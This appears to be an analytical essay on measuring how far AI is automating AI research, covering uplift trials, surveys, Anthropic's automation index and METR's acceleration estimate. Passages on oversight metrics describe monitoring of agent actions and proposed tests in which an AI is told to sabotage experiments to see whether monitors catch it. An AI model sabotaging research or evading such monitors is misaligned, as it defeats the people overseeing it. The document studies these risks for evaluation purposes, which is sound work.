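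The August 2026 test in which 12 models tried to reproduce an experiment on AI debate has the same limitation. The task would have looked uncheckable at first because the early attempts were so poor. GPT-4 Turbo filled the hardest parts of the program with placeholders. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a working debate, in one attempt out of three, and GPT-5.6 largely reproduced the experiment in all three. Researchers who reject every project idea from each new model may likewise fail to notice that the ideas need less repair than before.

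Newer tests leave more of the decisions to the agent. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved several that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. This suggests that a model can become much better at engineering while its judgement remains visibly weak.

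METR saw the same weakness across a broader set of challenges. In a study of models used inside four AI companies, METR set agents eight open-ended tasks, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgement. METR (2026) later evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 on a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Such tasks show what agents get wrong, but there are too few of them to measure how fast judgement is improving.

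Redwood Research found similar problems when it tried to automate its own small projects in early 2026. Agents sometimes wrongly judged a result to be good, or declared the work finished before trying any serious improvement. On a hard AI research task, they spent most of their time on minor adjustments. Many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project. Redwood expected that about 15 minutes of human advice each day would help an agent a lot.

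Evaluators could measure research judgement by recording how much advice an agent needs to complete a project to a fixed standard, and how often a person has to change its direction. If the advice fell from 15 minutes a day to 15 minutes a week, judgement would probably have improved, even if the agent still couldn't finish alone. People may also give less advice because they have stopped checking the work, so evaluators would have to agree on the standard beforehand.

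AI also still struggles with ordinary office research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that AI could not yet automate its work. The trial is a realistic test of the work done at a small research organisation, but 11 tasks cover only a little of what its staff do.

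Peer review results for AI-written papers are easy to misread, though they seem to offer an independent judgement of the research. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One received scores above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. But workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference, and people had chosen which of the system's papers to submit.

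Reviewers see only the papers that someone sends them. If one in twenty of a system's papers is acceptable, 45 attempts give it a 90% chance of producing at least one acceptable paper. A company could then publish an impressive paper even though the system usually chooses bad projects. To assess the system's judgement, an evaluator would need the full list of attempts and the reason for dropping each one that wasn't submitted.

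### Finding a fair answer key

Evaluators can test research judgement by backtesting, which means asking a model to predict research that was finished after its training data ended. This lets them use questions with known answers that the model could not have read in training. For example, DiffPure was a defence against images altered to fool AI systems, and an attack called DiffAttack later defeated it. An evaluator could take a model whose training data ended between the two papers, ask it how best to attack DiffPure, and have judges compare its proposal with the method that worked. Human researchers who had never seen the DiffAttack paper could answer the same question.

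However, research often has more than one good answer. A proposal unlike DiffAttack might have worked just as well, and only an experiment would show whether it does. Backtests also go out of date, because each new model has been trained on more recent papers. Evaluators then need new questions, and a higher score may mean only that the new questions are easier. Running the older models on the new questions too would help.

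Checks for leaked answers can be wrong. One check classified a December 2025 paper as memorised by Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released two months before the paper. It is safer to test models on experiments whose results nobody has published. The owners of those experiments could keep the answers on a separate system and release only the scores. The tests would then also include the failures that papers tend to leave out.

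Some questions will still need human judges, and blind panels can make those judges more reliable. Organisers would mix AI proposals with human ones, rewrite them all in the same style and to a similar length, and hide who wrote each one. They could plant a few test cases, such as a beautifully written proposal with a fatal flaw. If the panel preferred it to a plain proposal with a sound design, the organisers would know not to trust the panel's other scores. Discussions like those in TASTE could help, because they gave researchers a chance to correct simple misreadings. But discussion can also spread one confident person's mistake, so panels should record their scores before and after it.

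The models need similar checks when they act as judges. A model may change its verdict if someone describes the same proposal more enthusiastically. Evaluators could ask about each proposal in several ways, reverse the order of proposals in each pair, and report how often the verdict stays the same.

Evaluators can measure research judgement by limiting the budget for experiments. METR uses Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. An evaluator could give agents and skilled people the same number of training runs and compare the improvements. With only a few runs, agents would have to choose their experiments well, because they couldn't make up for bad ideas by trying everything.

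Redwood Research argues that an AI system that got more out of the expensive resources used in large experiments than the best human experts would effectively have research judgement at least as good as theirs. In early 2026, it thought this was at least several years away at the rate AI judgement was then improving. A fixed-budget test could show how the gap between AI systems and human experts changes. But the test sets the goal in advance, so it can't show whether an agent would have chosen a worthwhile problem.

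### Which test would warn earliest

The earliest usable warning would probably come from asking models to predict the results of a company's own unpublished experiments. Before each experiment, the model and several researchers would each give a probability that the new method will beat the existing one. Afterwards, an evaluator would score the forecasts, for example with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the method works and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

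Small improvements would show up in these scores long before a model could run a project alone. A company could collect many more cases than a panel of experts could grade, and small experiments would supply results within days. It could test every new model on the same old experiments, as long as it kept them out of training. Most importantly, a company could use good forecasts to choose experiments as soon as it had them, so the scores would measure something close to what speeds up research.

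The table compares this test with the alternatives.

| Test | Where the answer comes from | When it would show progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting unpublished results | Experiments | Probably earliest, through small gains in forecasts | Does not test whether a model can invent good ideas |
| Choosing between proposals | Experts | Early, with enough pairs | Experts often disagree |
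| Research on a fixed budget | Measured improvement | Later, once an agent can also carry out its ideas | The goal is given |
| Designing an evaluation | Experts | Early if graded finely, late if judges ask only whether it is useful | Slow and subjective to grade |
| Papers under review | Reviewers | Late | Selection and polish |

A forecasting test could give a false alarm, because a model might learn which methods usually work in one company's code and be useless elsewhere, or predict results well without ever producing a new idea. A company should therefore also test how much progress agents make on a fixed budget. If forecasts improved but agents made no more progress per training run, the model would be most useful for screening human ideas. If both improved, more of the research cycle would be close to automation.

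The warning would also disappear if the company trained the model on the test experiments, and the results of Wen and colleagues give it a reason to do so. Evaluators would then need to test the model on new areas of research to tell whether it had acquired general research judgement or had learned only what tended to work in that company's past projects.

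## How much of AI research is AI already doing?

Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them several times as productive, yet the best-known controlled trial of AI tools found that the tools slowed developers down. Part of the gap arises because the trial's data end in June 2025 and models have improved greatly since. Much of the rest comes from how people measure uplift. Nearly all the measurements cover coding better than research judgement.

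### Trials with and without AI

In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Without random assignment, developers would mostly use AI where it helps, and it would look more useful than it is. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers nevertheless thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

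METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
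| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

A developer who needs 18% less time per task can finish 22% more tasks in the same hours. But the confidence intervals for both later estimates include zero, and the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original group. METR also thinks the true gains were probably larger than these estimates, because the trial was no longer a fair comparison.

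### Why the later trial broke down

By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part in METR's study. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to put up with working without it.

One developer in the trial avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If a developer had one such task and nine others that take five hours either way, all ten would take 65 hours without AI and 47 hours with it, a saving of 28%. If the developer withheld the 20-hour task, the trial would measure no saving.

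Some developers were also less likely to finish a task they had submitted if METR had ruled out AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short.

Agents also make time harder to measure. A developer who starts three agents at once might finish three tasks in two hours. If each would have taken two hours by hand, and the developer logs two hours for each, the trial shows no gain even though output has tripled. Developers told METR that they also chose different kinds of work when they had agents, and that the quality of the results sometimes differed.

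It is unclear how much of the true gain these problems hid. To test the selection problem, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used deliberately high estimates for the missing developers and tasks, which gave a speedup of 20%. This figure is not a best guess. For the true speedup to be several-fold, the missing tasks would have to have gained far more than those in the trial. At least a few probably did, as the 20-hour tasks show.

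METR has considered shorter, better-paid trials, which might persuade more people to go without AI. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would remove some of the incentive to pick tasks. But even more people might refuse, and small effects would be harder to detect. Giving everyone the same task prevents them from selecting tasks but makes the trial less realistic. In METR's later trial on speeding up a training script, every participant had one of two models, so nobody had to work without AI. That design can show which model helps more, but not how much either one helps compared with no AI.

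The open-source trials are also only indirect evidence about AI research. Participants worked on existing software, so the results are better evidence about a lab's coding and debugging than about how it chooses experiments.

### What workers report

Surveys give much higher figures. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes an August 2025 survey in which 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic reported a 50% gain in productivity. Anthropic later asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, and they estimated an average gain of 152%. The company's figure for Claude Mythos was about fourfold, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes. *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) summarises METR's survey of 349 technical workers about the tools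 of early 2026.

| Respondents | AI tools | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | August 2025 | 1.5 times as productive |
| 16 Anthropic employees | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 times as productive on average, ranging from 1.3 to 8 times |
| 349 technical workers | Around March 2026 | 3 times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value |
| Anthropic employees | Claude Mythos | About 4 times as productive |

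The gap between speed and value in METR's survey makes sense if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, such tasks made up 27% of the work Claude assisted with. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish a normal 40-hour week's work in 25 hours, then spends the other 15 hours on extras that would have taken 60 hours by hand. Doing everything without AI would take 100 hours, so the engineer is working 2.5 times as fast. But if the extras are worth only ten hours of normal work to the team, the value of the week's output has risen by a quarter. Value is closer to what matters for research progress, so the lower figures in METR's survey are probably the better guide.

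People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up on ordinary tasks, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it and almost never find out. They can easily remember an agent writing a program in a minute and forget the hour spent fixing it. METR (2026) considers the difficulty of answering complex quantitative questions accurately to be the most severe problem with its own survey. Chan and colleagues add that people may overestimate the benefit while a tool is new, then underestimate it once they take the tool for granted. A company that repeats the same survey every few months could therefore miss real growth in uplift.

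A single answer can also shift the average of a small survey considerably. If only one of the 16 employees gave the highest answer, a 700% gain, leaving it out would lower the average from 152% to about 115%. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. For example, an employee can truthfully answer that a model could not replace a junior researcher, even if it has doubled the speed of everyone on the team.

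Even an accurate figure for uplift is hard to interpret. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research estimates that doubling would take about a fivefold acceleration of staff's work. By that estimate, a true fourfold uplift would be alarming, and Redwood would radically shorten its forecast timelines if it believed the figure.

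The effect of the roughly 12-fold uplift attributed to Anthropic staff in autumn 2026 likewise depends on how much of their work it covers. A researcher's total output would rise 12-fold if the uplift applied to everything they do, but only about 1.8-fold if it applied just to coding and coding had taken half of their time.

### Counting code instead

Measuring people's output avoids relying on their guesses. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This is Kwa's personal view, and others at METR dispute it.

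A simple economic formula shows how more code could translate into more research output. Let a researcher's output be *C*ᵃ × *R*¹⁻ᵃ, where *C* is the amount of code, *R* is all other work, and *a* is how much code matters. If *R* stays the same and *a* is one half, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output (the square root of 8). If *a* is one third, output doubles. But if half of the new lines are padding, useful code increases only fourfold, and the output multiples fall to 2 and 1.6.

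The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If people still had to review all the code, Claude could write the remaining 20% without making research much faster. The same article attributes 4.5% of public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Commits and lines of code are different units, but the contrast suggests that outsiders who watch public software would greatly underestimate how much AI companies use AI.

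### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a broader measure that covers many kinds of research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already described AI systems taking on a growing share of the company's AI development. The index is an attempt to quantify that share.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its own research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It then grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

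"AI leads" corresponds to level 4 on that scale, where AI does most of the task under supervision. If an engineer had broken the job into pieces and joined the results, it would more likely count as "AI collaborates".

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the AI R&D work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. News coverage such as Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put the 26% figure in the headline, but the rest of the distribution is just as useful. None of the work was fully autonomous, and more than 90% was at "AI collaborates" or above. At least 64% was therefore in the "collaborates" band, just below the work that Claude led.

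Steady progress can produce a jump from 1% to 26% in six months. Suppose the automation levels of all the tasks form a bell curve that moves up the scale at a constant speed. If 1% of tasks were past the "AI leads" line in February and 26% in August, about 85% would be past it the following February. If tasks that need research judgement are far behind the others, the rise would stall before then, and the level at which it stalled would roughly show how much of the work those tasks make up.

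The index also doesn't measure uplift. If the 26% were a share of working time and people no longer had to spend that time, they would be only 1.35 times as productive. For a fourfold uplift, they would also have to do the other 74% about three times as fast.

### Weaknesses of the index

Claude both does the work and rates it. A separate model gives the final ratings, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that investigated the tasks. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index made large errors of this kind, accepting almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. Anthropic could check the ratings with little effort by having people rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers. With a sample of 400 tasks, it could estimate the share of AI-led tasks to within about four percentage points. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access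 to its internal systems and data, partly so that they can monitor these figures.

Even with better raters, the records would still have gaps. Every command an agent runs leaves a trace, but a researcher may drop a bad idea during a walk or a lunch conversation. A sample of written records will probably contain too few of these decisions, and may overstate AI's role when a person's main contribution was an unrecorded choice. Owen's interviewees also said that planning takes little dedicated time, so even complete records might contain few tasks that consist only of judgement.

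The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. If small code fixes made up half of a lab's tasks but a fifth of its staff time, an AI that led only the fixes would lead 50% of the work by number of tasks and 20% by time. Neither figure measures how much progress the lab would lose without the people who choose its experiments. Weighting tasks by their importance to progress would be more informative, but it would require estimating that importance, which researchers disagree about.

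The list of tasks has a similar problem. Anthropic drew it from July 2026, when staff were already using AI heavily. Some tasks may be on the list only because AI had made them easy enough to be worth doing, and AI would naturally lead many of those. A list drawn from before 2025 would show more clearly how much of the old job AI had taken over, but it would leave out new work such as supervising agents. Publishing results for both lists would show how much the choice of list affects them.

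The tasks that AI does not yet lead may also be harder than the ones it leads, so the next 26 percentage points could take longer than the first 26, even though the bell-curve example predicts faster growth. Scores for each category would be much more useful here than the total. If Claude led 60% of coding tasks and almost none of the choices about what to study, outsiders would know that the rise came from execution. If its share were growing in both categories, they would have reason to expect automation of the whole research cycle sooner.

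The index can also change for reasons unrelated to what models can do. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies agree to slow frontier development. A security scare could also lead a company to restrict its agents, which would lower the index.

### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published less than two weeks before Anthropic's index, reports that OpenAI had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That task length is consistent with METR's November estimate of time horizons of up to 27 hours.

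OpenAI also reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that they write code faster and run more experiments than before. Their agents take on increasingly complex tasks and succeed more often. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures, because research has many other bottlenecks. The extra experiments could mean researchers are testing good ideas sooner, or testing weaker ideas because each test takes less effort.

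The "intern" milestone is about carrying out research tasks that a person has defined. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would presumably require AI to make many more of these decisions, though still under human supervision.

Chan and colleagues cite a figure that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. This covers the whole company, so it is weak evidence about research at its AI lab, Google DeepMind. It also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, the share of R&D work that Claude led, because a person may plan, direct and correct code that AI writes. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, a much larger share than the R&D work it led.

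Toner and colleagues warn that what outsiders know about AI R&D automation comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases like these. Each company chooses what to measure and when to publish it, so readers can't tell from OpenAI's intern and Anthropic's 26% which company has automated more.

### Fourteen ways to track automation

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They describe capability tests as leading indicators and warn that many of the other metrics lag. The table groups the metrics by what they would detect. Some of the finer distinctions in its last column are matters of judgement.

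| What they detect | Metrics | When they would move |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the work | Scores on tests of AI R&D; trials comparing AI, people, and people working with AI | Before automation |
| Whether staff rely on AI | Staff surveys; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time | During automation or soon after |
| Whether the company has changed around AI | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing power's share of R&D spending; actions that AI may take without approval | Mostly after, though permissions may change first |
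| Whether progress is faster | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | After automation speeds up research |
| Whether people can oversee AI's work | Tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage; tests for behaviour that developers don't want; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research | Tests before harm, defects and incidents after |

Time tracking would reveal changes that surveys miss. Software could record how much of the day researchers spend writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and checking the agents' output. A shift from writing code to reviewing it would be strong evidence of automation. But the software wouldn't distinguish hard checking from easy checking, or record problem-solving done away from the computer.

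Company accounts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a lab spends $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, computing power makes up 80% of its R&D spending. Tripling spending on computing power would raise that share to 92%, whether the lab used the extra chips to run automated researchers or to train a larger model. Chan and colleagues suggest separating these uses by tracking how much computing power goes to internal agents, to training and to serving customers. Anthropic's snapshot of its computing power covers only one week in July 2026, which is too short to show a trend.

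The number of researchers a company employs could understate how much of the work AI is doing. Until AI can do the whole job, it may make researchers more valuable, so a company might hire more of them as automation advances. Anyone waiting for layoffs could therefore miss most of the change. An earlier sign might be a widening gap between the most and least productive staff, if some people use AI much better than others.

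The oversight metrics matter because agents can do far more work than people can read. In August 2026, according to IT之家, Anthropic's real-time monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about 0.002% of them. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitoring misses a lot. To find out which, Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's monitoring catches it.

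### Execution is easier to see than judgement

Most of these measures, including code counts, time per task and computing use, would change if agents became much better at executing people's plans, but might hardly change if agents became better at choosing the plans. If choosing research directions made up 3% of a lab's tasks, fully automating it would move an index based on task counts by three points. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics.

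The proposed survey of high-stakes decisions is the most direct measure of research judgement in practice. Each time a company decided to launch a large training run or move chips from one team to another, the people responsible would record what AI had contributed, such as proposing the options, analysing the data, or making a recommendation that they adopted with little change. A company could add these questions to its existing approval process. However, the answers would be commercially sensitive, and staff might understate AI's role to protect their own reputations.

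If staff adopt more of an AI's recommendations, the AI might have become better at research, or busy staff might have stopped checking its advice. Companies could distinguish these explanations by asking staff to write down their own choice before they see the AI's. The disagreements would be the most informative cases, and a company could compare both options in small trials.

Such evidence would build up slowly. Suppose the AI and the staff disagreed on 20 decisions, and the AI's choice turned out better in 12 of them. If the two were equally good, the AI would still do at least that well about a quarter of the time. A company makes few decisions about its largest training runs. To notice an improvement before it was relying on the AI's choices, it would need to include many smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next.

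## How soon would faster research show in the pace of AI progress?

If AI speeds up research, better models should arrive sooner. The pace of progress is therefore a useful check on workplace data, because good decisions contribute to it even when nobody records them. But the evidence comes late, because faster research first has to produce a new model, and several models may have to appear before anyone can tell a faster trend from luck. On plausible assumptions, the public would learn that the pace had doubled about ten months to a year after research sped up.

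### Putting models on one scale

Measuring the pace over several years requires a scale that outlasts any one benchmark. A capability index merges many benchmarks, so a harder test can take over when strong models saturate an easier one. The usual method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In the version that Epoch AI used for an index of mathematical ability, the chance that a model of ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

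*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals *b* has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Suppose model X scores 73% on an old test and model Y scores 27% on a new one. If *a* is 1 for both tests, X is one unit above the old test's difficulty and Y is one unit below the new test's. A third model scored 95% on the old test and 50% on the new one, so the new test is about three units harder. Y is therefore about one unit more capable than X, even though it scored lower and the two models never took the same test.

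The size of a unit is arbitrary. To make its mathematics scale comparable with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch stretched it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. Anthropic's own version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few models have taken both the internal and the public tests, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

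### How long a faster trend takes to appear

To look for acceleration, an analyst plots each leading model's score against its date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. The later slope divided by the earlier one shows how much the pace has changed.

Suppose the best score has been rising by 14 points a year and the pace doubles. New models then pull ahead of the old trend by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month. Individual models also scatter around any trend. If the standard deviation of this scatter is 3 points, a typical new model will be two standard deviations, or 6 points, above the old trend after about five months. Smaller changes in pace take much longer to appear.

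| New pace relative to the old | Extra points per month | Months until the gap reaches 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.35 | 17 |
| 1.4 times | 0.47 | 13 |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 5 |
| 3 times | 2.3 | 2.6 |

These times are optimistic, because they assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly. A single high score is also weak evidence that progress has sped up. If the pace had not changed, about one model in 44 would land at least two standard deviations above the line by chance, so an analyst who checked ten models a year would have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm each year.

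Telling a faster pace from a one-off jump takes longer still. A company that trains one unusually large model might gain 6 extra points at once and then continue at the old pace. After five months, it would be 6 points ahead of the old trend, just as if its pace had doubled. After another five months, it would be 12 points ahead if the pace had doubled and still 6 if it had not.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

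In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch fitted the curves to results up to a cutoff and checked how well they predicted the next six months, so that a curve wouldn't score well just for matching past data. It then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the check.

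The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch also checked that the result was not simply due to companies releasing models more often.

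A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suspects that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too few to reveal a change in the trend.

The faster trend began in 2024, when coding agents were still weak, so AI doing AI research is an unlikely cause. A new way of training models is a better explanation. A capability index can therefore show that progress has sped up, but not whether AI caused it. An outside evaluator would need evidence from inside a company to find that out.

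### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR obtained such evidence between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when it studied whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

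Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models for this assessment. METR did learn the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let it put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

In conclusions published on 5 November, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, by METR's estimate, the company's benchmark gains over the latest year matched its gains over the previous two years.

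| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The same test results are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration and with nearly a tripling, which is an example of Lewis's objection to capability scales.

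METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case adding those companies' models could distort the comparison.

METR's team guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. If the pace has exactly doubled, then without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR was much less inclined to credit AI with the start of the acceleration in late 2025, and thought other factors probably played a large part in it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

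The staff METR interviewed mostly described AI as helping people with research. One said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers reported "signs of life". The assessment is therefore good evidence that better execution can speed up progress considerably, but weak evidence that AI has acquired research judgement. The index also provides little evidence about judgement, because nearly all of its tests have answers that a computer or a language model can grade.

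### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

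Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions matter more for METR's explanation of the acceleration than for its estimate of the pace. Outsiders can fit their own lines to the published AECI scores, but they can't evaluate METR's reasons for the 80% guess because Anthropic removed them. Even someone with full access might disagree with the guess, since METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

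Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It had sole control over its methods and conclusions, and it disclosed facts unflattering to both parties. Anthropic could decline requests for data, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. That risk would usually push an evaluator towards milder conclusions, so it is a poor reason to think METR exaggerated.

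Anthropic's publications seem to have given outsiders too mild a picture. In August, the company's public risk report called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, though a speed-up above twofold seemed plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. Readers of the public report could not have known how close to twofold these figures were. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

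### Other explanations for the faster pace

The most obvious alternative explanation is more computing power. AI companies usually get better models by spending more on training, so a sharp rise in Anthropic's spending could have produced the same graph. METR says it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Its data are private, but someone who can see how much computing power went into each model could check this fairly easily.

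A one-off jump is harder to dismiss. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, and a single large improvement can make a fitted trend steeper. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the later trend was still 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the pace was assumed to change ten weeks after the jump. On these fits, a jump explains some of the acceleration behind METR's figure of 1.9, but not most of it. METR likewise found a lasting change more plausible once it included newer unreleased models.

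Researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and their improvements then have to go into the next training run. So if AI caused the acceleration that METR dates from October 2025, the systems involved must have been in use by then or earlier, which rules out Mythos. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

Hiring may also have contributed to the acceleration. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes, by dprkay's count, mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. By METR's guess, hiring and all other causes besides AI account for about a fifth of the acceleration, but a company that rapidly added strong researchers could plausibly get more than that from hiring.

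The most serious alternative comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist pointed out that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced large-scale training in reasoning and then pulled ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's pace of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from the same kind of training, a year later. The best models in the industry are not improving about four times as fast as before 2024, as they should be if coding agents had added a second speed-up on top of the first.

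This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI helped to start the acceleration, but differs on what has sustained it. OpenAI's faster pace stayed roughly constant after 2024, which suggests that a new training method can keep progress at double speed for a long time without much help from AI. METR may have had good evidence against this in the redacted material, but the public evidence does not settle the question.

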